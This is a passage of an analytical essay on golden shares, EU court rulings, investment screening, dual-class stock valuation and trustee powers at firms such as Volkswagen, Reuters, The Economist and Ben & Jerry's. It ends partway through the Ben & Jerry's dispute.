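When the European Court of Justice rules that a golden share breaks the treaty, the losing government chooses how to comply, as Ganza explains in *Free movement of capital and Golden Shares in Volkswagen*. It can repeal the special right, or amend it and hope the new version passes the proportionality test. France and Britain soon gave up the rights the court had ruled against. Germany kept the most valuable part of its special rights in Volkswagen, and Portugal kept its golden shares until it needed a rescue loan.

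### Werner's explanation

Werner (2017) argues that governments gave up golden shares readily if they had equivalent protection, such as a sector regulator, and resisted if they had none. Earlier research had explained governments' responses to European judgments mainly by pressure from interested groups and the harm done by legal uncertainty, but Werner argues that neither was decisive for golden shares. The study covers France, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Italy. In ECGI's summary, France and Britain had other protection, while Germany and Italy did not and resisted for a long time.

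Werner (2015), in *Why is the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted?*, describes the powers the British government had over the airport operator BAA besides its special share. The Civil Aviation Authority limited what BAA could charge at its three London airports, which gave the government a strong influence over BAA's profits and investment. BAA also needed planning permission for new runways, so even a buyer who owned all its shares would depend on the government to expand Heathrow. When ministers gave up the special share in 2003, the transport department said that legislation could deal with the concerns behind it.

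France had used its golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine before the court ruled on it. By early 1999 low oil prices had weakened Elf, and there were rumours that Shell might bid. The government wanted Elf to merge with another French company, TotalFina, but Elf's managers refused. TotalFina launched a hostile bid in July, and the government said it would use its golden share to stop Elf from seeking help abroad. Elf gave in in September. The finance minister, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, thought the merged company, the fourth-largest oil company in the world, would be too big for a British or American rival to buy. France therefore had little need for the golden share by the time it lost in court in 2002.

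This merger is an awkward example of a protective equivalent because it did not exist when the government created the golden share, and the government used the share to bring the merger about. ECGI's summary of the 2017 study describes a different French fallback, an existing system for screening foreign investment in energy. Both may have reassured ministers. But a government nearly always has some other power over an important company, so a researcher who already knows that the government gave up its golden share can probably find one. With only five countries, it is hard to rule out that the study's equivalents were found this way.

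France also planned a new golden share in Gaz de France. In 2006 the government arranged a merger between the company and the utility Suez to keep out the Italian company Enel. In support of the golden share, it cited the 2002 judgment that had let Belgium keep its veto at the gas company Distrigaz, by then part of Suez. The Commission approved the plan. Mallinder (2006) found this puzzling and suggested that the Commission might have feared losing in court. Ministers would have had less reason to want another golden share if investment screening had fully protected French interests in energy. But they may simply have learned from Belgium how to design one that the court would accept.

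### Volkswagen

In the 1950s, workers, unions, the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony all claimed to own Volkswagen. Germany argued in the European Court of Justice case *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2007) that the workers and unions gave up their claims in a 1959 compromise, in return for protection against a single dominant shareholder. A 1960 law then privatised the company, and the federal government and Lower Saxony each kept 20%.

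The law set several rules for Volkswagen that other German companies did not have. Some concerned the supervisory board, which oversees a German company's managers. Workers' representatives hold half its seats.

| Rule in the Volkswagen law | Ordinary German rule | After the 2008 revision |
|---|---|---|
| No shareholder can cast more than 20% of the votes | Listed companies cannot cap votes | Repealed |
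| Major decisions need more than 80% of the shares represented at the meeting | 75% | Kept |
| The federal government and Lower Saxony can each appoint two supervisory board members while they own any shares | At most three between them | Repealed |
| Opening or moving a factory needs two-thirds of the supervisory board | No special majority | Kept |

The 80% rule gave Lower Saxony a veto with one-fifth of the shares. Suppose every shareholder attends a meeting and everyone except Lower Saxony votes for a merger. The merger gets exactly 80% of the votes and fails, because the law requires more than 80%. Under the ordinary rule it would pass. The voting cap protected Lower Saxony further, because even an investor with 60% of the shares could cast no more votes than Lower Saxony. The two-thirds rule for factories also gave the workers a veto.

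The Commission sued over the first three rules in 2005, after the federal government had sold its shares. Germany argued that the law merely recorded a private agreement among the people with a claim to the company. The court replied that parliament had made the agreement a statute, so the parties could no longer change it by themselves. Germany also said the rules protected workers, jobs and small shareholders. According to the European Court of Justice's *The Volkswagen Law restricts the free movement of capital* (2007), Germany failed to explain why protecting them required these particular rules.

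The judges had objected that the voting cap and the 80% rule together gave public shareholders considerable influence for a smaller investment than ordinary company law would require. In 2008 Germany repealed the cap and the right to appoint board members but kept the 80% rule, reasoning that the rule was not unlawful without the cap. A court in Hanover agreed in November of that year. Germany then proposed that it and the Commission ask the European court what the ruling meant, but the Commission refused because it considered the meaning clear.

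The Commission sued Germany again and asked for two penalties, according to the European Court of Justice's *La Cour de justice rejette le recours formé par la Commission* (2013). The first was about €283,000 for every day Germany failed to comply after the new judgment, or roughly €103 million a year. The second was about €31,000 for each day since the 2007 judgment, which came to some €68 million by October 2013. The court dismissed the case and accepted Germany's reading of the 2007 judgment.

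The 2013 ruling established only that Germany had obeyed the earlier one. The judges did not decide whether the 80% rule was lawful on its own, and Ganza thinks the Commission could still challenge it separately. They also refused to consider a similar rule in Volkswagen's own articles, because the first case had concerned only the law. Even if Germany repealed the law, Lower Saxony could presumably use the rule in the articles to block its removal.

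The carmaker Porsche wanted to take over Volkswagen, its much larger rival. Werner reports that Porsche supported the Commission in the dispute and that its plan ultimately depended on abolishing the law. Porsche could buy a majority of the votes, but a contract giving it full control of Volkswagen required a larger majority, which Lower Saxony could block. The takeover failed, but the law was not the only obstacle, since Porsche had also borrowed heavily to buy Volkswagen shares.

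Unlike Britain's £1 special shares, Lower Saxony's veto came with real equity, so the state loses money when Volkswagen does badly. *Niedersachsens CDU-Chef bringt Verzicht auf VW-Dividende ins Spiel* (2026) reports that Sebastian Lechner, the leader of the state's Christian Democrats, suggested in November 2026 that the state temporarily forgo its dividend.

The state's stake limits the conflict with investors but does not remove it. In the model by Bebchuk and colleagues, a controller with 20% of the profits would accept up to €4 million in lost company value for each extra €1 million of private benefit. For Lower Saxony, that benefit might be keeping jobs in the state. Because Volkswagen has shares without votes, the state's share of the profits is smaller than its share of the votes, so the loss it would accept is higher than €4 million.

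Unlike a special share, Lower Saxony's veto at Volkswagen depends on the size of its stake, so new shares can dilute it. If Volkswagen doubled the number of voting shares and Lower Saxony bought none, the state's stake would fall to 10% and it could no longer block a decision alone. The state can stop such an issue, because issuing new shares at Volkswagen requires a majority of more than 80%, rather than the three-quarters that German law normally requires. But if the company badly needed the money, Lower Saxony would have to buy a fifth of the new voting shares to keep its veto without harming the company.

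Lower Saxony was still using its position in 2026. It opposed closing Volkswagen factories, and five of the company's six western German assembly plants are in the state, according to HNonline.sk's *Volkswagen čelí odporu proti zatváraniu závodov, Dolné Sasko žiada zachovanie priemyselnej základne* (2026). In September the state said it would block any plan to separate three core divisions from the company, Vimal (2026) reports in *German state Lower Saxony opposes Volkswagen division spin-off plan*. That month it also warned Volkswagen against getting round the law, according to *Niedersachsen warnt VW vor Aushebeln der Mitbestimmung* (2026). If divisions became separate companies, rules written for Volkswagen itself might no longer cover decisions about them.

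The state may be more flexible than these statements suggest. Two months earlier, *Volkswagen kann bei Werksschließungen auf Niedersachen zählen* (2026) had relayed a magazine report that the company could count on the state's support for savings plans. A shareholder that needs Volkswagen to stay profitable has a reason to accept some cuts.

### Portugal Telecom

Portugal privatised its main telephone company in 1995 and kept 500 special shares, compared with about a billion ordinary ones. Courthouse News reports that the special shares gave the government a veto over major changes at the company.

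In 2010 the Spanish company Telefónica offered to buy Portugal Telecom's stake in Vivo, a Brazilian mobile operator. Portugal Telecom's shareholders voted to accept, but the government used its special shares to block the sale. Days later, on 8 July, the European Court of Justice ruled against those shares in a case the Commission had brought in 2008. Portugal said it needed the veto to keep the telephone network running in a crisis, a war or a terrorist attack. The court found that Portugal had not explained how the shares would help, and that the government had too much discretion over when to use them.

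The veto over Vivo made this defence look weak, because selling a stake in a Brazilian company would not have prevented emergency calls in Portugal. The government seems to have wanted Portugal Telecom to remain a large international business, and a telephone regulator could not have protected that interest. This complicates Werner's explanation. A protective equivalent can replace a golden share only if it protects what ministers care about, which may differ from what they tell a court.

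Telefónica raised its offer and bought the stake later that summer. Portugal Telecom also arranged to buy into another Brazilian operator, Oi, so it could stay in Brazil. The government therefore seems to have gained something from its veto, as Britain had when it obtained promises from BP by threatening to use its Britoil share. Portugal still held the special shares and could have tried to block the second offer, but it would have been using a power that the court had just declared unlawful, against the wishes of the company's shareholders.

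Portugal kept its golden shares in three companies for another year, then abolished them in July 2011 as a condition of its €78 billion rescue, according to IR Impact's *EU and Germany square up over ‘VW law’* (2011). Greece also gave up its golden shares under the terms of its rescue, ECGI reports.

In this case the state itself needed capital, and it had run out of willing lenders. The Commission, which had been suing Portugal over golden shares for a decade, helped negotiate the loan. Portugal had kept its golden shares despite losing in court, but it could not do without the loan.

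### From golden shares to investment screening

Some governments tried to keep their vetoes by moving them into a different law. In February 2006 the Commission warned Spain not to use its golden share against a €29.1 billion bid by the German company E.ON for the Spanish utility Endesa. Mallinder reports that the prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, responded by giving the national regulator the power to block bids. The veto could still be challenged in court. *Privatisations and golden shares* (Antonaki, 2019) includes a later judgment against Spain over its energy sector among the golden share cases.

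Investment screening has proved more durable. It lets a government review and block foreign purchases of companies without holding any share in them. Italy had no equivalent protection when the Commission challenged its golden shares, so it replaced them with a law known as the "golden power". The law covers strategic assets in sectors such as defence and energy, whether or not the state ever owned the company. Ministers can oppose a purchase, attach conditions to it or veto certain company decisions.

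Britain's National Security and Investment Act lets ministers review purchases of companies and assets, and block or undo those that threaten national security. It applies to British buyers too. In the 1990s, the government would have needed a special share or a competition case to stop a dangerous takeover of an electricity company, but under the Act it could intervene without either.

The European Union's first screening regulation, adopted in 2019, set up a system for governments and the Commission to exchange information about foreign investments. It did not require countries to have screening laws, but 24 of the 27 members had one by the end of 2024, according to ECGI. Governments reported 477 investments through the system that year.

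EU institutions agreed a stricter version of the foreign investment screening regulation on 11 December 2025. It entered into force on 16 July 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026), which describes mandatory screening in every member state as the most fundamental change. According to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI screening regulation*, that requirement is likely to have little practical effect, because 26 members already had screening laws and Cyprus was about to follow. Other parts of the regulation may matter more. Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026) reports that every member state will have to screen investments in a common list of sectors, including military equipment, energy and artificial intelligence. Member states will also have to screen purchases that foreign investors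 make through EU subsidiaries, which investors could otherwise use to avoid the rules.

Each government still makes its own decisions and can screen more widely than the regulation requires. As of December 2026 the regulation is in force, but member states have until 17 January 2028 to bring their laws into line with it. Barth, Kemp and Coleman (2026) note that several have already started.

Screening is easier to defend under European law than most golden shares were, partly because it burdens investors within the EU less. Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that golden shares deter all investors, including domestic ones who pose no security risk, and so make it more expensive for a company to raise money. A screening law can target the buyers who worry the government. However, a broad or unpredictable law could depress share prices in much the same way as a golden share.

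The veto over buyers has therefore mostly changed its legal form, and it now covers thousands of companies that never had a golden share. Governments have lost much of their power over how companies run their business. The golden shares in KPN and Elf covered decisions such as borrowing and asset sales. A typical screening law gives a minister no say over these unless they involve a sensitive purchase, although Italy's goes further. Screening usually cannot stop existing owners from closing a factory. This is partly why Lower Saxony, which cares about factories as well as takeovers, would find it a poor substitute for its veto.

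Golden shares may also return alongside screening. ECGI's *Patrons Council Roundtable London Executive Debrief 2026* (2026) reports that participants were reconsidering them for strategic industries, partly because of geopolitical competition. They discussed judging golden shares by whether the benefits to society outweigh the distortions they cause.

Growth in outside capital does little to weaken a screening law, because shareholders cannot repeal it and a large new foreign investment can trigger a review. But only a state can replace a lost veto by passing a law. A private trustee who gives up a veto usually has no regulator to take over the mission, so if Werner is right, trustees have more reason than ministers to keep their rights.

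## Do investors discount or dismantle shares that separate votes from money?

Investors who object to another party's control right can pay less for the company's shares or try to remove the right. Researchers have looked for both responses in data on thousands of companies. Most of the data concern dual-class stock, because golden shares are too rare for detailed statistics and mission bodies are rarer still.

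Buyers of dual-class stock can demand a discount for the founder's extra votes, as investors can in a company under a government veto. If they judge the cost of those votes correctly, they earn a normal return, and the loss falls on whoever sold them the shares. Researchers can therefore detect the discount in valuations but not in later returns, which reflect only what investors failed to expect.

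### Golden shares

*Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2008) studied 141 companies that governments in developed countries had privatised and listed before 1997. Governments held a large block of votes or a golden share in 65.2% of them at the end of 1996 and in 62.4% four years later.

Bortolotti and Faccio's figures suggest that golden shares almost never disappeared, but their method could hardly have detected any disappearances. They identified golden shares from the prospectuses for the original sales, which they found for 104 companies. Their percentages imply that 65 of these companies had golden shares in 1996 and the same number did in 2000. One of their British examples is Southern Electric, whose special share had expired in March 1995. They also count voting caps and rules about directors' nationality as golden shares.

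A European Commission survey is better evidence on whether these rights survive. The Portuguese thesis *Golden shares* reports that the Commission found special rights in 141 companies in 2004 (coincidentally the size of Bortolotti and Faccio's sample). The number was lower than in a similar 1997 survey, at least in the countries that had joined the EU before 2004.

*Reluctant privatization* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2006), an earlier version of the study, tested whether government control lowered a company's value. It paired each privatised company with a private one of similar size, usually from the same country and industry, and compared their market-to-book ratios (the market value of a company's shares divided by their value in its accounts). Government vetoes and appointment rights were not associated with a statistically significant discount. Oxera had expected one because a veto can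 deny shareholders the premium a bidder would pay.

Companies in which the state owned more shares were worth more relative to their pairs. The researchers suggest that investors expected governments to rescue these companies. Governments bailed out seven of the 49 companies they still controlled (about 14%) and six of the 92 others (6.5%), but these numbers are small. The 2008 version reversed the test, using market-to-book ratios to explain how many votes the state kept, and found that more valuable companies had smaller state holdings. The link between state ownership and value therefore seems fragile.

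Neither version found a clear link between golden shares and value. A sample of this size could easily miss a modest discount, and an average could hide a large discount at the few takeover targets. The British electricity companies' share prices rose sharply when a bidder appeared, so investors seem to care about a veto when it might block a takeover.

### Dual-class stock and market value

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick compiled the first comprehensive list of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. Insiders, mainly founders, their families and executives, held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the claims on profits. Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the accounting value of its assets, was higher when insiders had a larger economic stake and lower when they had more votes.

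But companies don't adopt dual-class stock at random. Gompers and colleagues tried to correct for this with instruments, which are characteristics that should affect a company's value only by affecting whether it has dual-class stock. One was whether the company was named after a person. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, doubt that this works, because such a name often indicates a founder or family whose presence could affect the value directly. With the instruments, the effect of votes almost entirely lost its statistical significance, but the finding that investors pay less when insiders have less money in the company mostly held up.

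Gompers and colleagues found no reliable difference in later returns, which suggests that share prices already reflected the structure. Adams and Ferreira describe a similar finding by Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter, who followed 2,622 companies that went public between 1990 and 1998, including 253 with dual-class stock. The dual-class companies did not perform worse afterwards, but their shares sold at lower prices relative to earnings, so insiders paid for their extra votes by accepting a lower price for shares at the start.

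Masulis, Wang and Xie studied 503 dual-class companies to find the source of the discount. As insiders' votes rose relative to their economic stake, chief executives earned more, investors reacted worse to acquisitions, and each dollar of company cash added less to the share price. These results fit the theory that controllers with small stakes serve themselves. However, the ratio can rise because insiders have more votes or because they own less of the company, and the study can't separate the two effects.

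### How the valuation changes with age

These studies mix young companies with old ones. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022) followed 695 dual-class and 7,582 single-class companies that went public in the United States between 1980 and 2019. They matched 563 of the dual-class companies with single-class companies in the same industry that were similar in size and profitability and had listed within two years of them.

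| Years since listing | Dual-class company's Tobin's Q relative to similar single-class companies |
|---|---|
| First year-end | About 0.30 higher |
| 2 to 4 | 0.10 to 0.20 higher |
| 5 and 6 | About 0.10 higher |
| 7 and 8 | A discount appears |
| 9 or more | About 0.20 lower |

At the first year-end, the dual-class companies had an average Q of 3.20, about 14% above the 2.81 of their matches. Without matching, they looked less valuable at every age, partly because they tended to be larger and in different industries. The timing of the later discount is uncertain, because it appeared only after nine years in two of the three further tests that Cremers and colleagues ran.

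The early premium was largest at companies still run by a founder aged 49 or younger. Cremers and colleagues suggest that extra votes protect a young founder's plans from impatient investors, but that this protection becomes less useful as the plans succeed or fail. The wedge also widens as insiders sell low-vote shares or the company issues more of them to outsiders. The average wedge rose from 14.7 percentage points at the first year-end to 22.7 at the eighth. Part of that rise reflects which companies stayed in the sample, since the wedge grew by only 2.6 points over five years among the 251 companies with complete records.

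Companies whose wedge had widened lost about 0.5 of Q relative to single-class companies, while the others lost about 0.2, which was not statistically significant. This comparison is the closest evidence in the data on what happens when outside capital grows while control rights stay fixed. The comparison may overstate the effect of the wedge, because founders may sell shares when they expect the company to do badly.

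### Why few founders give up their votes

A company can abolish its dual-class structure by converting all its stock into one class. Only 124 of the 695 companies, or about 18%, did so within nine years of listing, most often between the fourth and sixth years. Many of the other structures didn't last either. Of 497 companies with ownership data, 107 had converted within eight years, 199 still had dual-class stock, and 191 had dropped out of the data, for example because they were taken over or had listed too recently.

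Shareholders seem to gain when a company converts. Cremers and colleagues found an average rise in Q of 0.14 in the year of conversion, and Lauterbach and Pajuste had earlier found gains in Europe. Smart and colleagues estimated that 37 converting companies earned abnormal returns of 5% to 6% around the change. These companies chose to convert, so others might gain less.

A founder who gives up control by converting to a single share class receives only part of the resulting gain in the company's value. Suppose converting would raise the value of a $10 billion company by 5%, or $500 million. A founder who owns 30% would gain $150 million and would refuse if control were worth more than that to them. After selling down to 10%, the same founder would gain only $50 million. This helps explain why conversions become rarer as companies age, even though investors then have more reason to want them.

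A takeover can also end a dual-class structure, and the controllers' extra votes don't always prevent one. Adams and Ferreira describe a study of 142 American companies that switched to dual-class stock between 1978 and 1998. Buyers had acquired about half of them by 2004, the same rate as for similar single-class companies. Both classes received the same price per share in every takeover, so the controllers got nothing extra for their votes.

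Extra votes also don't guarantee that a founder stays in charge of the business. In Adams and Ferreira's own data on companies that listed from 2000 to 2025, chief executives who left did so an average of 3.95 years after listing at dual-class companies and 4.66 years after listing at single-class ones. A founder who is no longer chief executive can still control the votes.

### Ritter's returns

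Investors have become more willing to buy dual-class stock. In *Initial Public Offerings*, Ritter (2026) counts 15 dual-class companies among the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025. Across all industries, 37 of 90 companies (41%) were dual-class, compared with about 10% for the whole period since 1980.

Ritter also measured how these shares performed over three years, starting from the closing price on the first day of trading.

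| US listings, 1980–2024 | Companies | Average return | Relative to the stock market | Relative to similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

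The last column compares each company with one of similar market value and market-to-book ratio. Dual-class technology companies outperformed those matches by almost 19 percentage points. Outside technology, dual-class companies did worse than their matches and only slightly better than new single-class listings. A few huge successes may also have raised the average across the 309 stocks considerably.

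Selection could produce the technology gap even if extra votes harm investors. In a hypothetical group of 100 technology companies, ten are so promising that their shares would beat similar stocks by 30 points, and the other 90 would lag by 5. Founders of the ten can insist on dual-class stock because investors are so eager to buy, and the structure lowers their shareholders' returns by 4 points. The dual-class companies then beat similar stocks by 26 points while the single-class companies lag by 5, even though every dual-class company would have done better with a single class of stock.

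Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues (2021) found that founders with more bargaining power kept a wider gap between their voting power and their economic stake. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021), which summarises the same research, adds that founder control was more likely at younger companies with more valuable patents. Venture capital firms have also accepted dual-class stock. According to Adams and Ferreira, 4.1% of the companies they backed went public with it between 2000 and 2012, compared with 38.8% of the technology companies they backed between 2013 and 2025.

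However, selection explains high returns only if investors underestimated these companies. If investors had known how good they were, the first day's closing price would have reflected it, and the shares would not have outperformed afterward. Ritter's averages can't distinguish selection from another explanation, which is that control let talented founders pursue slow projects that ordinary shareholders would have cut short, and investors were surprised by how well this worked.

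Ritter's results don't contradict the discount at older companies either, because his three years fall within the period when Cremers and colleagues found a premium. Selection could explain part of that premium too, although sales at the matched companies grew at similar rates, 41.9% a year with dual-class stock and 39.9% without it.

### Sunsets and index rules

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 against letting dual-class control last forever. They expected its benefits to fade and its costs to grow, while the founder, whose consent is normally needed to end it, would have little reason to give it up. They proposed a sunset, under which shareholders with no ties to the controller would vote after a fixed number of years on whether to extend the structure. If they refused, all shares would become one class. Cremers and colleagues think their results support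 such a vote, but no earlier than seven years after listing. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, an American investors' group, asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require sunsets of no more than seven years.

Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, who are also law professors, opposed sunsets based on age in a 2019 article. The statistics also give some reason for caution. An average discount after seven years doesn't mean that every company has one, and the discount appeared later in some tests, which makes seven years look somewhat too precise. A fixed date would treat a thriving founder-led company like a stagnant one. Founders might also raise less money from the public if they couldn't keep control, a drawback that Adams and Ferreira raised in an earlier survey.

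Other proposals depend less on age. Bebchuk and Kastiel later discussed limiting the gap between votes and economic stake, which would force founders who want control to keep a real economic stake. Chemmanur and Jiao suggested reducing the extra votes at companies that persistently perform badly. Aggarwal and colleagues found that founders with stronger bargaining power were less likely to accept a sunset, so letting each company choose its own may not help where it matters most.

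Index providers could apply pressure in a different way, because index funds automatically buy the shares in an index. In 2017, after Snap sold non-voting shares to the public, S&P Dow Jones stopped admitting companies with more than one share class to its main American indices, though existing members could stay. It dropped the rule in 2023. The rule had not visibly discouraged founders, since 56 of the 121 technology companies that listed in 2021 had dual-class stock by Ritter's count. Leaving out large, popular companies also makes an index a poorer guide to the market, which hurts the provider and its customers.

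### What carries over to a holder with no stake

Dual-class founders usually own a lot of the company. In the sample that Gompers and colleagues studied, insiders held about 40% of the claims on profits. That gives a multiplier of 1.5 in the formula from Bebchuk and colleagues, which sets no limit when the stake is zero. But Cremers and colleagues cite a finding that about a fifth of dual-class companies in a broad American index had controllers who owned less than 15% of the equity. Even a 5% stake can be worth a fortune if the company is large.

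In about 15% of the dual-class companies that Cremers and colleagues studied, the high-vote shares paid smaller dividends than the others or none at all. Those shares seem closer to a golden share, but their holders may have owned ordinary shares as well. The researchers checked only that excluding these companies did not change their results, so we don't know how investors valued those companies. Anthropic's Class F share is similarly hard to classify because it has no economic rights, but each of the co-founders who control it also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

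The finding that companies are worth less when insiders have a smaller economic stake suggests that investors would pay least for a company whose controller has none. This inference goes well beyond the data and assumes that the controller wants what founders want. A trustee cannot take a higher salary as chief executive or buy other companies to build an empire, two of the ways Masulis and colleagues thought insiders hurt investors. A veto over a few decisions also takes much less from investors than a founder's control of every vote.

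The evidence on removal applies more easily to trustees who hold no shares. Founders sometimes convert their stock or agree to a takeover because they profit from the higher share price. A trustee without shares would gain nothing from either, so investors have less to offer it in return for its control. But a founder with most of the votes can outvote dissatisfied investors, whereas a trustee whose powers depend on a charter clause may have no votes to defend it.

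## Have private companies kept overseers who own no equity?

The European golden share rulings do not require private trustees and independent directors to justify their powers. Trustees at Reuters and The Economist have kept their powers for decades, although the Reuters trustees waived their main limit for one buyer. The independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's avoided open conflict with the company's owner for about twenty years. They defied the owner in 2021, and by early 2026 all of them had left the board.

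### Reuters and the Thomson family

Newspapers owned the Reuters news agency until it sold shares to the public in the 1980s. The Baron (2013), a website for people who have worked at Reuters, quotes a principle from 1941 that the agency must never "pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction". The public sale made that much harder to guarantee, because anyone could buy shares.

Reuters therefore set up a separate company, whose directors and members are known as trustees, to hold a single Founders Share. According to Thomson Reuters, which now owns the agency, the share let the trustees cap any investor's stake in Reuters at 15% and veto certain changes to Reuters' constitution. It also carries extra votes when somebody seeks a significant stake, much as the government's share in Britoil did. Thomson Reuters says the trustees' "absolute refusal" to relax the 15% limit defeated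 several attacks on the agency's independence after the listing.

The trustees relaxed the limit in 2008, when the Canadian publisher Thomson bought Reuters for about $17 billion. The Thomson family controlled the publisher through a holding company, Woodbridge. By May, Woodbridge and its associates had about 54% of the votes in the merged group, according to The Baron's *Thomson family raises its stake* (2008). This was more than three times the old limit.

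The trustees got promises in return, as the British government did when it let BP take Britoil. Thomson Reuters' merger filings include an agreement to support the trust principles and a revised covenant with the trustees. Woodbridge promised to use its votes to support the principles, and the trustees exempted it from the limit for as long as the Thomson family controlled it. Woodbridge's promises have no fixed end, unlike BP's. The trustees also kept the Founders Share and can still use it against anyone other than Woodbridge.

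A family majority is hard to reconcile with a rule against control by "any one interest". The trustees could answer that the rule exists to keep the news free from bias, and that a long-term owner bound by contract might serve that aim better than scattered shareholders. They also faced an offer that Reuters' investors wanted, and refusing it would have cost those investors whatever premium the $17 billion included.

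In 2013 The Baron asked the trustees' chairman, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, about a possible sale of the editorial business. He guessed that the trustees would use the share again to prevent it, and promised to recommend this to the board. Such a public warning helps a little, because an owner who wants to sell the newsroom knows to expect opposition. But it was one chairman's prediction and did not bind later trustees.

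### The Economist's trust shares

The trustees of the Economist Group hold trust shares, which carry no dividends and no general vote. They must approve any transfer of certain special shares, which carry the right to appoint directors, and they have a say in who becomes chairman. Press Gazette reports that the trustees also appoint the editor of The Economist, that no shareholder may own a majority of the group, and that none may cast more than 20% of the votes.

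The largest test of these rules came in 2015, when the publisher Pearson sold its half of the group. EXOR, the Agnelli family's investment company, agreed to pay £287 million and raised its holding from 4.7% to 43.4%. The voting cap limits EXOR to less than half the votes that a stake of that size would normally carry.

EXOR paid £227.5 million for 6.3 million ordinary shares and £59.5 million for 1.26 million special shares, or about £36 per ordinary share and £47 per special share. Some of this 31% premium presumably reflects the special shares' right to appoint directors, so EXOR paid extra for influence even though the rules prevented it from gaining control.

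The group bought back the rest of the ordinary shares Pearson held so that no other large investor could take them. It paid partly by selling the London building where its journalists had worked since the 1960s. Rupert Pennant-Rea, then chairman, said the board's priority was to secure the group's independence, and InPublishing reports that the trustees fully supported the deal. Shareholders do not seem to have suffered, since the group expected the buy-back to raise earnings and dividends immediately.

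The trustees were in a much easier position than those at Reuters because nobody was offering every shareholder a premium for the whole company, and the new investor accepted the cap. Anyone who bought the Rothschild family's large stake would face the same cap. The trustees' powers have survived a change of main shareholder intact, but the buyer did not try to overturn them.

### Editors at The Times and The Wall Street Journal

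Rupert Murdoch accepted a weaker safeguard when he bought The Times and The Sunday Times in the early 1980s. The British government approved the purchase on the condition that the owner could not appoint or dismiss either editor without the agreement of independent directors. About a year later, Murdoch pressed Harold Evans, the editor of The Times, to leave. Evans resisted and then resigned, so the independent directors never voted on a dismissal.

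Much the same happened at Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal. Murdoch won over its controlling family partly by agreeing to a special committee that could veto the hiring or firing of the top editors. Within months of the takeover, the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, agreed with the new owner to resign, and the committee learned of this only afterwards.

Overseers who can veto an editor's dismissal cannot stop the editor from resigning, and the person who sets the editor's budget and speaks to them every day has many ways to push them to resign. The safeguards may still have had some value, since the owner had to negotiate with editors it might otherwise have fired. But the overseers depended on the editor to resist long enough for them to act. The Economist's trustees have not had this problem, partly because no single shareholder there has enough power to make an editor's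 job impossible.

### The bargain at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through dual-class stock when it went public. By 1999 the company's share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and buyers became interested. Unilever bought the whole company in 2000. To get the deal, it agreed to an unusual division of power, which Fried and Reiter reconstruct from the merger documents.

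| Unilever | The independent directors |
|---|---|
| Appointed the chief executive, who ran the business without needing the board's approval | Held nine of the eleven board seats and chose their own successors |
| Had primary responsibility for finance and operations | Had primary responsibility for the social mission |
| Kept every power not expressly given to the board | Could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged harmful to the brand's integrity |
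| Owned all the shares | Decided how to divide the company's charitable donations |

The documents also allowed only a majority of the independent directors to request an independent director's removal. On paper, this made them about as secure as overseers can be. But the staff and whoever ran the website answered to Unilever's chief executive, so the directors could forbid some things but had nobody to carry out their orders.

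For about two decades this arrangement worked without a public fight. The board chose to support causes with new flavours. It says that it objected in 2008 when the chief executive proposed closing the plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever dropped the plan, so the board may have saved the factory. Tensions were frequent, and at times the directors considered suing. Unilever owned all the equity throughout, so the directors' lack of an economic stake was not enough by itself to destroy the arrangement.

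### The decision on Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, including in territories Israel occupied in 1967. Activists began pressing the board about those sales around 2014. In July 2020, two years after Anuradha Mittal became chair, the board told management to plan to end distribution in Israeli settlements in those territories.

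The company rewrote the licence that October to cover only the State of Israel. Zinger kept selling in the settlements because Israeli law forbids a business to refuse customers because of where they live. The board could therefore leave the occupied territories only by ending Zinger's licence.

On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence saying the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to this and told NBC News so the same day.

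Fried and Reiter think the directors exceeded their mandate. The merger agreement tied the directors to the company's historical mission, which Fried and Reiter summarise as sustainability, non-profits, philanthropy and opposition to certain farming methods. The company's articles describe that mission as nonpartisan. The directors relied on their responsibility for the social mission and the brand. The articles also mention eliminating injustice in "international communities", which supports the directors' position more than Fried and Reiter acknowledge. The directors settled their first lawsuit before any court decided the question.

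More than thirty American states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Late in 2021 the activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was building a stake in Unilever, advised its chief executive to end Ben & Jerry's boycott. None of these investors had any power over Ben & Jerry's directors, so the financial pressure fell on Unilever.

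In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit brought by Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to end. The settlement gave Zinger outright ownership of the business in Israel and the occupied territories, along with the rights to its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued within days. They had a right to block the chief executive's use of the trademark, but Unilever, the parent company, had transferred part of the trademark to Zinger.

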